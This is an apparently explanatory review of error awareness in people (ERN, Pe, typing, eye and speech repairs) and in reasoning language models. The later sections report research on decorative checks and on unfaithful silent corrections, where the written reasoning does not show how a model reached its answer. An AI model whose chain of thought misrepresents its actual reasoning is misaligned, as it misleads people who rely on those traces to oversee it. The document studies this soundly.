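Each trial showed a row of seven letters. Participants had to respond to the middle letter, the target, and ignore the six identical letters beside it, called flankers. Each of three keys had two letters assigned to it. For one participant, P and W might go with the first key, M and V with the second, and X and K with the third. The target and the flankers always belonged to different keys, and participants knew that the flankers' key was always wrong.

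On two thirds of the trials, a meaningless pattern covered the target after 133 or 250 ms. On the rest, the pattern was there from the start and no target appeared. Suppose a participant sees three Ps, the pattern and three more Ps. She cannot tell whether the second or the third key is right. But if the Ps lead her to press the first key, she can work out that she has made an error. After each response, participants judged it correct, judged it an error or said they were unsure.

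Of the 33 participants, 21 flagged more than 40 per cent of these errors. Dumsky and colleagues based their main analysis on these "good detectors", whose judgements on trials without a target were close to ideal.

| Key pressed, no target shown | Judged an error | Unsure | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flankers' key | 81.6% | 17.7% | 0.8% |
| One of the other two keys | 2.9% | 93.0% | 4.2% |

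When the target was visible, participants reported 84.0 per cent of the errors in which they pressed the flankers' key, so not knowing the right answer hardly affected them.

Dumsky and colleagues analyzed brain responses only from trials that participants had judged appropriately. When a target had appeared, errors produced both an ERN and a Pe. When no target had appeared, responses with the flankers' key differed from correct responses by only −0.08 microvolts in the ERN time window (*p* = 0.749), but they produced a Pe of 2.43 microvolts. Participants thus reported these errors without a reliable ERN, as the two-system view predicts.

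People were unsure about their guesses with the other two keys, and these guesses produced a smaller Pe of 1.54 microvolts. Such a guess has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, while a response with the flankers' key is certain to be wrong, so the Pe may grow with the probability of an error. Alternatively, people may have taken some guesses for errors and others for correct responses, with the average mixing the two.

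### How far the result reaches

The 12 participants outside the main analysis made up more than a third of the sample. They detected errors about as well as the others when the target was visible, but without a target they flagged few errors and their Pe was smaller. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that these people failed to notice that they had pressed the flankers' key, or did not use the rule that it was always wrong. They may have relied more on activation of the right response, the kind of information behind the ERN. If so, some people can be aware of an error without an ERN, while the ERN still matters to how others detect errors, but the group is too small to settle this.

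The absence of an ERN also depends on which correct responses the errors are compared with. Trials without a target have no correct responses, so Dumsky and colleagues used those from trials on which the target was visible for 133 ms. When they used the 250 ms trials instead, the difference was statistically significant (−0.55 microvolts, *p* = 0.011). They attribute this to differences between the correct responses in the two conditions. Consistent with that explanation, guesses differed from the 250 ms trials by almost the same amount (−0.53 microvolts), and guesses did not differ reliably from responses with the flankers' key. This last comparison is the most informative, because both responses were made to the same kind of display and only one was certain to be wrong.

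Even with the more favourable comparison, the data do not rule out a small ERN. The standard error of 0.24 microvolts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to +0.4. The average ERN on the 133 ms trials was only −0.55, just inside that interval. In a direct test between the two conditions, the ERN was not significantly smaller without a target (*p* = 0.214).

The ERN changed significantly across the three conditions and the Pe did not, but that alone does not show that the conditions affect the two signals differently. Showing this requires a direct comparison of the two changes, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.054).

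Di Gregorio and colleagues' earlier result makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two studies share a task and three authors. *Dissociating early and late error monitoring with the target-masking paradigm* (Steinhauser, Dumsky and colleagues, 2025), a conference summary, reports a further experiment in which heart slowing and pupil widening after errors are linked differently to the ERN and the Pe. Together, these findings make it hard to maintain that the ERN is the only source of evidence for awareness, but it could still be one of several. Klein and colleagues suggest this when they treat the ERN as a response to single pieces of evidence and the Pe as the sum of those pieces. Dumsky and colleagues accept that the ERN may contribute in this way.

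People in their experiment could also infer an error from a rule, which is an unusual way to find out about one. A typist whose finger slips has no such rule and may depend more on information about the right key.

### Correlate, cause or by-product

A *correlate* of awareness is anything that tends to occur with it, for whatever reason. If researchers could remove a *cause* of awareness and change nothing else, people would become aware of fewer errors. A *by-product of reporting* occurs because participants have to judge their response or signal an error, and it might be absent when someone notices an error without being asked.

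The Pe is clearly a correlate, and pressing a button cannot be its cause. Participants in Dumsky and colleagues' experiment pressed a key after every response, whatever they judged, and the question appeared only after the Pe. The Pe also appears when people don't have to signal their errors. Murphy and colleagues tested 14 more people, who did half of the task without the second button. In that half, the voltage in the time window of the Pe averaged 2.22 microvolts after errors, compared with 4.17 after reported errors in the other half.

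Some of this gap must come from errors that people did not notice. In the half with the second button, they reported 77 per cent of their errors. If they noticed as many in the other half, and unnoticed errors added nothing to the average Pe, that half's average should still have been about 3.2 microvolts. This rough calculation suggests that having to report errors enlarges the Pe, and Dumsky and colleagues cite another study that found a larger Pe when people had to signal their errors. But without reports, researchers can't tell which errors people noticed.

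It is harder to show that the Pe contributes to awareness rather than following from it. Murphy and colleagues argue that it contributes, because it predicts reports from 180 ms after the error and peaks 80 to 90 ms before the second press. But people need time to move a finger once they have noticed an error, so they may already have been aware of it before the Pe peaked.

Brain damage offers a more direct test. Maier and colleagues (2015) studied people with lesions in the front part of the anterior cingulate. These patients had impaired rapid error monitoring but could still signal their errors. This is evidence that awareness of an error does not require the early process, and Dumsky and colleagues cite the study in favour of two systems. A comparable test of the Pe would have to disrupt the brain activity that produces it, leave the ERN intact, and count how many errors people still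 report.

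## Correcting an error without noticing it

People sometimes correct an error that they cannot report, and eye movements provide the clearest cases. In the antisaccade task, people who wrongly glance at the target usually look to the other side straight afterwards. Mokler and Fischer (1999), in *The recognition and correction of involuntary prosaccades in an antisaccade task*, asked people at the end of each trial whether they had glanced at the target. On average, they failed to recognise half of their wrong glances, though this share varied widely between individuals.

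Participants looked at the wrong side for 95 ms when they did not recognise the error and 145 ms when they did. When people made the same detour on purpose, they looked at that side for 222 ms. The unrecognised glances were also smaller, so people had less to notice in less time.

In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, Harsay, Spaan and colleagues (2012) counted corrections in 14 people who judged each of their eye movements. They corrected 93.1 per cent of the errors they did not report but only 63.5 per cent of those they did. People whose eyes stay on the target have longer to realise where they are looking, so they are more likely to report errors they don't correct. The difference therefore doesn't mean that awareness gets in the way of correction.

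Corrections can follow so quickly that the brain must have begun preparing them before the error was over. In *Face perception influences the programming of eye movements*, people chose between pictures of faces and vehicles and first looked at the wrong picture on 16.6 per cent of trials. About 91 per cent of their next eye movements went to the right picture, with a median delay of 82 ms. In *The Stochastic Early Reaction, Inhibition, and late Action (SERIA) model for antisaccades*, which models the antisaccade task, the timing of 2,989 corrective movements also suggests that the brain started planning them before the wrong glance had ended.

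*LATER models of neural decision behavior in choice tasks* offers a simple explanation. The two possible eye movements race each other, and people make the one that reaches a threshold first. If the race continues after the wrong movement has won, the correct one reaches the threshold a little later and looks like a correction. This would not require detecting the error, just as the late votes in Rabbitt's committee did not.

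The size of the corrective movement complicates this explanation. Suppose the target appears 10 degrees to the left, so the person should look 10 degrees to the right. If she first glances at the target and then moves her eyes 10 degrees to the right, they only return to the centre. Mokler and Fischer found that corrective movements were about twice as large as the wrong glances, whether or not people recognised the error. The brain must therefore have taken account of where the eyes had gone. It could do so without representing the first glance as an error, by storing the goal as a place on the screen and calculating the movement from wherever the eyes are.

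### When the screen contradicts the fingers

Typists can usually notice an error both by feeling it in their fingers and by seeing it on the screen. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump made these two sources conflict in *Cognitive illusions of authorship reveal hierarchical error detection in skilled typists* (2010). As skilled typists typed, the computer secretly inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly and corrected some errors they had made.

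| What the fingers did | What the screen showed | Typing speed afterwards | Usual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed correctly | Correct word | Normal | Correct |
| Made an error | Error | Slower | Error |
| Typed correctly | Inserted error | Normal | Error |
| Made an error | Repaired word | Slower | Correct |

Typists accepted blame for errors the computer had inserted and took credit for words it had corrected. Their fingers slowed only after errors they had made themselves. According to *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, a later experiment by Snyder and others found the same pattern of slowing.

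Logan and Crump inferred that two control loops check typing separately. The outer loop handles words and compares the text on the screen with what the typist meant to write. The inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and monitors the fingers. If the typist means to write "harvest" and hits g instead of h, the inner loop can detect the slip and slow the next keystroke. But if the computer changes the g to an h, the screen shows the intended word and the outer loop detects no error. This division also fits a finding cited by Pinet and Nozari that expert typists hit the right keys but know surprisingly little about where those keys are.

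The repaired words in the bottom row come close to error detection without awareness, but the typist may have felt that something was wrong and then changed her mind when she saw the right word. She had good reason to trust the screen, since outside the laboratory it hardly ever shows a letter she did not type. Because she reported only at the end of the word, her report could miss a brief earlier suspicion. The slowing and the reports are also averages, so some of the slowing may come from errors that typists did report.

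Something similar happens in speech. Pinet and Nozari cite work by Lind, Hall and others (2015), who found that when people say one thing but hear their own voice say another, they believe they said what they heard.

### Backspaces that typists deny

Pinet and Nozari did not alter the screen, so only the typists could correct their errors. In the first experiment, some typists who used the backspace and then denied an error might have pressed the wrong answer key or misunderstood the question. In the second experiment, 85 typists therefore typed out "yes" or "no". Whenever they had used the backspace, they were also asked whether they had tried to correct something, even if they had just denied making an error.

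Participants denied making an error in 394 (10.3 per cent) of the 3,817 words in which they had made one and pressed backspace. When asked directly whether they had made a correction, they still denied it in 241 of those 394 words. That is a small share of the 3,817, about 6 per cent, but Pinet and Nozari only needed to show that such corrections occur. Some of the 241 denials may be careless answers, since participants also claimed many corrections they had not made.

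Typists could also have noticed the correction and forgotten it by the end of the word. Pinet and Nozari argue against this. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of words, but the share of unreported corrections was highest at the first and last letters. This makes forgetting less likely but does not rule it out, because memory for one's own brief finger movements may not work like memory for a list.

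Unreported corrections were slightly faster than reported ones. On average, typists pressed the backspace 385 ms after the previous key when they did not report the correction and 395 ms when they did. They took another 164 ms and 182 ms, respectively, to type the next letter. Typing speed before the error and after the repair did not differ reliably between reported and unreported corrections. Typists failed to report 23 per cent of the corrections that produced the right word, but only 11 per cent of those that did not.

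Pinet and Nozari explain both findings with one mechanism. When the brain detects an error, it replaces the wrong letter with the next most active one and recruits attention at the same time. If the typist typed g instead of h, and h is the only other letter still strongly active, the repair is quick and probably right, and it may finish before attention is engaged. If j and b are active too, they compete with h, so the repair takes longer and fails more often, and the typist has time to notice the error.

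The causation could also run the other way. A successful correction leaves the right word on the screen, so the typist may believe she made no error, as typists did in Logan and Crump's experiment when the computer repaired their errors. Pinet and Nozari think this less likely because their typists could see the screen throughout, including the wrong letter. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to control whether a correction succeeds.

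### Slowing down after an error

People often respond more slowly on the trial after an error, but researchers disagree on whether this *post-error slowing* depends on noticing the error. To test this, Kirschner and colleagues had participants press one key for numbers below 55 and another for numbers above it, but a third key for 49, for 62 and for any number that repeated the previous one. After each response, participants judged whether it had been right.

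Of the 70 people recruited, 63 provided usable data and 58 entered the analysis of slowing. On average, participants reported 58 per cent of their errors. They responded 11.5 ms more slowly after a reported error than after a correct response, but did not reliably slow down after unreported errors. Kirschner and colleagues suggest from this that slowing requires awareness. They urge caution, however, because they found no difference in slowing when they compared reported and unreported errors directly. Their test may have been too weak to detect slowing after unreported errors.

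The design may also have affected the result. The next number appeared at least 800 ms after the response, so a brief slowing could have faded by then. Participants also made their judgements with the same kind of key press as their responses, and Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the speed of the next response.

Earlier studies had conflicting results for both speed and accuracy after errors. Kirschner and colleagues cite four that found more slowing after reported errors, but others found no slowing or even faster responses after them. Klein, Endrass and others (2007) found that accuracy improved only after reported errors, while Endrass, Klawohn and others (2012) found that awareness made no difference to accuracy.

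Navarro-Cebrian, Knight and Kayser (2013), in *Error-Monitoring and Post-Error Compensations*, found adjustments in brain activity only after errors that people were aware of and sure about. These adjustments included a drop in alpha activity, a rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second that researchers use as an index of arousal. The finding agrees with Kirschner and colleagues' interpretation, but a change in brain activity does not show that people went on to behave differently.

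Slowing isn't specific to errors, either. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Event-Related Potentials for Post-Error and Post-Conflict Slowing*, asked 16 students to press a button when a circle appeared, but to hold back if an X replaced it. The next response took 370 ms on average after an ordinary press, 415 ms after a failure to hold back, and 404 ms after a success. The last two figures did not differ reliably, so much of the slowing may have been a reaction to the X.

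Chang and colleagues also found that the Pe was larger after errors that preceded a slow response, whereas the ERN was not. They conclude that slowing is related to awareness, but they infer awareness from the Pe and did not ask the students about their errors. By contrast, Kirschner and colleagues compared individuals and found that people whose ERN differed more between reported and unreported errors slowed down more after reported ones (*r* = −0.39, *p* = 0.045), while the Pe had no such relationship with slowing.

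In the typing experiments, typists slowed down after errors that the computer had repaired, even though they usually did not report those errors. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that all slowing requires awareness. The slowing affected keystrokes made within a fraction of a second, whereas Kirschner and colleagues measured responses on the next trial. The immediate slowing may come from the inner loop, and the later slowing from a more deliberate change of strategy.

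### Repairing speech

Speech repairs are the human corrections most like backtracking in a language model. A speaker can't erase a word she has said, so she corrects it by saying more, as in "Turn left, no, wait, right at the bank." Willem Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, divided such repairs into three parts. The speaker breaks off, often adds an *editing term* such as "uh" or "no, wait", and then says the replacement.

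Speakers can also catch a wrong word before they say it. In "Turn, uh, right at the bank", the speaker may have silently corrected "left" to "right", or may just have needed a moment to find the word. These covert repairs are therefore difficult to count. Speakers who correct themselves without an editing term such as "no, wait" may be just as aware of the error as those who use one. Someone who says "left, right at the bank" may not think the error worth commenting on.

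Levelt proposed that speakers monitor themselves with the same system they use to understand other people. They can apply it to the sound of their own voice and to *inner speech*, the form of the words they have prepared but not yet said. This would explain how speakers can repair errors before or after saying them. On this account, people who have trouble understanding speech should also have trouble detecting their own errors.

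*Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, 2011) proposes that the error signal comes from the process of producing words. If a speaker means to say "cat" but says "dog", both words are strongly active, and the conflict between them signals a likely error before she hears anything. This applies the conflict account of the ERN to speech. Nozari and her colleagues tested the proposal in people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. These people's ability to detect their own errors was strongly related to their ability to produce words, but not significantly related to their comprehension. This is evidence against the view that people detect their speech errors only through comprehension, though people without brain damage may still use both comprehension and production.

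The conflict account helps explain how a speaker could correct an error without being aware of it. The competing word is already active, so it can replace the wrong one as soon as conflict is high. Pinet and Nozari describe the evidence for this as mixed. Some spoken corrections are very fast, and studies suggest that young children and people with aphasia can correct themselves without explicit awareness. But speakers also correct a larger share of their errors when they make more of them, which suggests that they have some control over whether to repair. An automatic process could still carry out the repair, just as breathing is usually automatic even though people can control it.

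Pinet and Nozari studied typing partly because errors are more common in typing (about 10 to 15 per cent) than in speech (under 1 per cent). They propose that their mechanism also works for whole words, but their evidence comes from letters. Replacing "left" with "right" in a sentence may take more planning than replacing a g with an h, which would give the speaker more time to notice.

### Adjustments with and without a report

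People can redirect their eyes, and apparently press backspace, after errors they do not report, and typists can slow down after errors they deny making. These adjustments all happen within a fraction of a second, usually while the right response is still active. There is better evidence that slower reactions need awareness. For example, Harsay and colleagues cite studies in which changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and pupil size, appeared only after errors that people reported.

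Awareness may not cause these slower reactions. Kirschner and colleagues point out that strong evidence of an error could produce both the report and the slowing, without one causing the other. Steinhauser and Yeung's incentives could help separate these possibilities because they changed how readily people reported errors. If slowing depends on recognising an error, the average slowing over all errors should increase when people report more of them, but if slowing depends only on the evidence, the average should stay the same.

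## What happens when a model announces that it was wrong

A speaker who says "left, no, wait, right" has usually noticed that "left" was wrong. Reasoning models often write similar phrases. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), about 97 per cent of the phrases signalling reconsideration in text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 are "wait", rather than alternatives such as "recheck" or "think again". Whether "wait" shows that a model has detected an error depends partly on how the model came to write it.

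### How models come to write "Wait"

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a *base model*. The text includes forum posts, dialogue and worked solutions in which people write "wait" and "no, that's wrong", so a base model can learn to put such phrases where people would.

Two later kinds of training can make these phrases common. In *distillation*, developers train a model on chains of thought that another model wrote, and it picks up that model's phrases. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the solutions with correct answers more likely.

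Suppose two of eight solutions are right, and a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A common method scores each solution by its distance from the average in standard deviations, which gives +1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Every token in a right solution gets +1.73, including any "Wait", whether it follows an error or a correct step. Training therefore makes "Wait" more frequent if solutions that contain it tend to succeed.

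The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 whose developers rewarded only right answers and the required format (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during training, and "wait" was nearly absent at first but spiked after step 8,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that the base model was already writing "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, so the model may not have discovered self-correction by itself during training, as the spike seemed to suggest.

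*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. It counted a model as using the word if the model wrote it at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Distillation into a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
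| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row improved by a median of 42.9 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 17 of them almost never used the word "wait." In OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from every stage of training, the frequency of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens in a phase that added chains of thought to the training data. Reinforcement learning then raised the frequency from 4.9 to 12.4. One of the resulting solutions, which includes the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1," contains the word 36 times.

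Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues trained a small model on solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, although the model's accuracy had risen from 41 to 77.6 per cent. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that, in other small models, only about 6.3 per cent of chains of thought contained changes of strategy marked by such phrases, and that these changes did not become more common with training. How often a model writes "Wait" thus depends heavily on its training data and the details of its reinforcement learning, so it is a poor measure of how many errors the model detects.

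### Steering a model into backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the internal state that leads to backtracking. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it by distillation from R1. The reasoning model worked through 300 prompts, and another language model, GPT-4o, marked the sentences in which it backtracked. From the hidden states *h* at the tenth of 32 layers, Ward and colleagues then calculated a direction:

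*v* = average *h* shortly before backtracking − average *h* overall

"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The direction therefore reflects a state that arises before the model writes "Wait". Ward and colleagues calculated the direction separately for the reasoning model and the base model, using the same text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

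Adding either direction to the reasoning model's hidden states made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. The base model seems to already represent whatever the direction stands for, and distillation seems to have made this state lead to backtracking.

Ward and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the direction only raises the probability of the token "Wait". They multiplied the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for each token. The direction from the base model did not give noticeably higher scores to "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective at producing backtracking.

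Ward and colleagues also tried adding random noise, the average hidden state, and directions taken from other kinds of sentences. All of these had less effect, although noise alone made "Wait" noticeably more frequent. The noise result comes close to a case where the model announces an error it hasn't made, but the noise might also have disrupted the calculation and created an error for the model to detect.

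The word count is an imperfect measure, because a model can write "wait" without backtracking. GPT-4o confirmed backtracking in 63 per cent of the sentences the count picked out without steering, but in only 48 per cent under strong steering, so some of the added words may have appeared without any backtracking.

A state can reliably cause backtracking without detecting errors. Ward and colleagues chose sentences in which the model backtracked, whether or not it had made an error, and they counted trying another approach as backtracking even when nothing was wrong with the first. In one of their examples, about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the model's reasoning is sound when it writes "wait, another approach is to think about the cube". The direction could therefore represent uncertainty, or having reached the end of a line of thought.

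An error detector would have to respond differently to wrong and right steps, and Ward and colleagues did not compare the two. They found that the direction was a poor predictor of backtracking in text written without steering. It was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. They suggest that the direction is one of several states that contribute to backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model.

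### Checks that do not affect the answer

Most announcements of an error leave the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) examines what eight reasoning models write after they first reach an answer. More than 90 per cent of their reflections confirmed that answer, and mostly fewer than 2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with the right one. A check that confirms an answer can still be a real check, as when someone re-adds a column of figures and gets the same total. Researchers therefore have to interfere with a model's checks to find out whether it uses them.

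Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought by up to 3, or deleted the step if it contained no numbers. They cut the text off after that step, added "The final result is", and compared the probability that the model gave its original final answer with and without this change. They then repeated the comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed.

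| | Step unchanged | Step changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps unchanged | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps changed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the step hardly affects the answer because the earlier steps already lead to it. In the second row, the earlier steps are unreliable, and the model does use the step. The *true-thinking score* is the average size of the two differences, here 0.155. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very little effect on the answer *decorative*, and use a score of 0.005 or less as the cutoff.

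A 2026 revision of the paper applied the method to newer models solving mathematics problems. Nearly 60 per cent of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent in Nemotron3-Super-120B. The revision extends the result to these models but isn't an independent replication.

One of their examples is a problem about the side of an octagon. The model calculates 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and recomputes the expression to seven decimal places, which again gives 4.14. Every step of this check scored below 0.005, so different numbers in the check would have barely changed the model's answer, even when the earlier numbers were also wrong.

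The percentages cover steps of every kind, and most of the decorative steps were ordinary calculations, so the percentages do not show how many announcements are decorative. The method may also underrate announcements, because the model has to answer immediately after the step, which excludes any effect the step would have had on what the model wrote next. A "Wait" that leads to a useful check could itself score close to zero.

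Zhao and colleagues could also make a model use a correct check that it had written but not used. They selected cases in which errors they had put into the earlier steps led the model to a wrong answer despite the check. They then steered the hidden states of the check along the average difference between steps with high and low scores. At best, this corrected about 51 per cent of the answers.

### When announcements accompany uncertainty

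In larger models, announcements are related to the model's internal state. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their hidden states while they answered multiple-choice questions. In 215 of R1's 522 chains of thought, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. These chains contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

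Boppana and colleagues conclude that such passages reflect genuine uncertainty. The difference is evidence that not all of them are empty habit, but they still appeared about once every 50 steps when the probe was confident throughout. Harder questions may also produce more uncertainty and more reconsideration. Being unsure of an answer is also different from detecting an error, since a model can be unsure of a right answer or confident of a wrong one.

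If a model announces an error it has already detected, its internal state should change before the announcement. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps in the probe's prediction within ten steps of each announcement. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump on one set of questions, but not on a harder set. For GPT-OSS, the announcements tended to come before the jumps. These results changed considerably with the sizes chosen for the window and the jump, so they do not settle which comes first.

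In some cases, then, a model may write "Wait" first and find the error as a result, because a fresh look at the problem often follows that word in the text it learned from. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked models the same question again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" added, and accuracy improved when the models had been uncertain. Because the experimenters wrote the announcement, any error detection in the second attempts came after it.

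### False alarms in people and models

To test how closely "wait" follows errors, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences. The table compares the result with students' judgments of their own key presses in Shalgi and Deouell's betting experiment. Its last column shows sensitivity (*d*′).

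| | After an error | After no error | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students report an error | 50.1% | about 2% | about 2 |
| OLMo-3 base model writes "wait" | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning writes "wait" | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

Reinforcement learning made "wait" a better guide to errors, but also more common after correct steps. If 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, the trained model would write "wait" after 74 of them and after 229 of the 900 correct steps, so only 24 per cent of its announcements would follow an error. At the same error rate, about 74 per cent of the students' error reports would be correct.

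The comparison is rough. The students were asked about errors, whereas a model also writes "wait" to introduce a check or a new idea, so a "wait" after a correct step does not always signal an error. The experimenters also inserted the errors in OLMo-3's text, so the test shows how the model responds to errors in its input rather than to errors it has made.

When a person reports an error after a correct response (a false alarm), she usually believes she made one. Typists, for example, accepted blame for errors the computer had inserted, and Steinhauser and Yeung's classifier could partly identify people's false alarms from their brain activity. In a false alarm, the person has something like an error signal, but it is wrong.

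A model's "Wait" after a correct step could have a similar cause, if its hidden states resemble those that follow real errors. It could also be a habit that appears whether or not there is any sign of an error. Kou and colleagues examined only the text, which is the same in both cases, so the 25.4 per cent may include both.

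## Right answers after uncorrected mistakes in model reasoning

A model can also write a wrong number in its chain of thought and still give the right answer, without ever writing "Wait" or correcting the number. This resembles what the typists did when they pressed backspace and then denied making an error, except that a backspace removes a particular letter, whereas a model may reach the right answer without referring to the wrong step at all.

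In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted such recoveries by the text leading up to them. They took correct solutions to maths word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed a number on which the answer depended, deleted everything after it and let the same model continue. Annotators classed a recovery as *faithful* if the model identified the error, and as *unfaithful* if the right value appeared without explanation.

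The appendix gives a broader definition than the main text. It also counts a recovery as faithful if the model redid the calculation, or just wrote the right value next, without mentioning the error. "Faithful" recoveries therefore include both announced and silent corrections, and the published figures do not separate the two.

### What makes models recover

In one experiment, Yee and colleagues raised the chosen number by 1 or 101. The table gives results for GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, as percentages of all responses.

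| | Faithful, error of 1 | Faithful, error of 101 | Unfaithful, error of 1 | Unfaithful, error of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51 | 81 | 28 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 2 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 7 | 29 | 72 |

Every model recovered more often from the larger error, but the increase came from faithful recoveries in GPT-4 and from unfaithful ones in Claude 3 Opus. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds have distinct mechanisms. They also write that whatever increased one kind decreased the other, but in Llama 3 both increased. Where the two kinds do move in opposite directions, this is partly arithmetic. GPT-4 recovered from 98 per cent of the large errors, so one kind could hardly become more common unless the other became less common. A single recovery process could produce the same results if models differ in how much of their working they write out.

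Results from a changed prompt support this simpler reading. When Yee and colleagues told GPT-4 to watch for and fix mistakes, its rate of faithful recovery on GSM8K rose from 52 to 65 per cent, while its total recovery rate rose only from 79 to 80. Much like Steinhauser and Yeung's incentives, the instruction seems to have changed how openly GPT-4 recovered more than how often it did. On the other three problem sets, however, the total rose more, by 4 to 8 points.

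Recovery also depended on where the error was. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95 per cent of errors in numbers that had appeared correctly earlier in the text, and from 79 per cent of errors in newly calculated results. When the same wrong result appeared twice, it recovered from only 26 per cent of these errors. A model that checks its work would do better when the text still contains the right number, but so would one that just picks the number with the most support.

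### Silent corrections in unaltered text

Yee and colleagues inserted the errors themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for silent corrections, which they call *restoration errors*, in unaltered text. Five models each solved about 23,000 maths and physics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the solutions step by step. It flagged restoration errors in at most 0.12 per cent of solutions with right answers on GSM8K and about 2 per cent on two harder sets.

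In one flagged solution, Bernadette has a drive of 16 minutes and wants to arrive 5 minutes before Wayne. The model first writes that she must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it changes this to 21 minutes, without marking the earlier claim as wrong, and reaches the right answer. This fits the definition of a silent correction. In another solution, the model writes *y* = 2 × *y* and later *y* = 2 × 70, which may be only a slip in notation. In a third, the model writes that someone must stand at least one foot outside a dragon's range to be safe, which is hardly an error. Because cases like the last two are flagged, the flagged shares are probably too high.

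Arcuschin and colleagues found no evidence of restoration errors apart from likely contamination, meaning that the models had probably been trained on these problems and could have learned the answers. Their evidence for contamination is indirect, since the models reproduced the wording of two competition problems from a different set. They expect that a better evaluation might find real cases, and they did not look for restoration errors in reasoning models.

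Citations of Arcuschin and colleagues do not always reflect what they found. Even though Arcuschin also co-authored it, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that silent corrections "appear frequently" in multi-step maths problems and cites Arcuschin and colleagues for this.

### Three plus four makes six

The strongest claim for silent correction comes from Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of thinking and then an answer for the user, which usually contains its own short worked solution. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain of thought containing an arithmetic error, put it at the start of a reasoning model's thinking, and let that model write the rest.

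One problem is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contains the error 3 + 4 = 6 for the number of eggs she uses. The model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, continues with 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and gets $20. In its answer, it then writes 3 + 4 = 7 and gets $18, which is correct, but it doesn't mention the 6 or the $20.

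Phan and colleagues tested three models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On GSM8K, between 55 and 78 per cent of runs ended with a right answer after wrong thinking. The thinking itself reached the right conclusion in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, more often corrected the error during its thinking (42.7 per cent of runs) than only in its answer (20.1 per cent).

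Phan and colleagues call corrections made during thinking explicit, but they sorted the runs by whether the conclusion was right. If a model replaced the 6 with a 7 during its thinking, with no comment on the change, that correction would also count as explicit.

They also tried adding "Wait" after the inserted error. In the example with the ducks, the model writes that something doesn't seem right and checks its figures, but it uses 6 eggs again and confirms the $20. It then gives the correct answer, $18, without noting the change.

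### Solving the problem a second time

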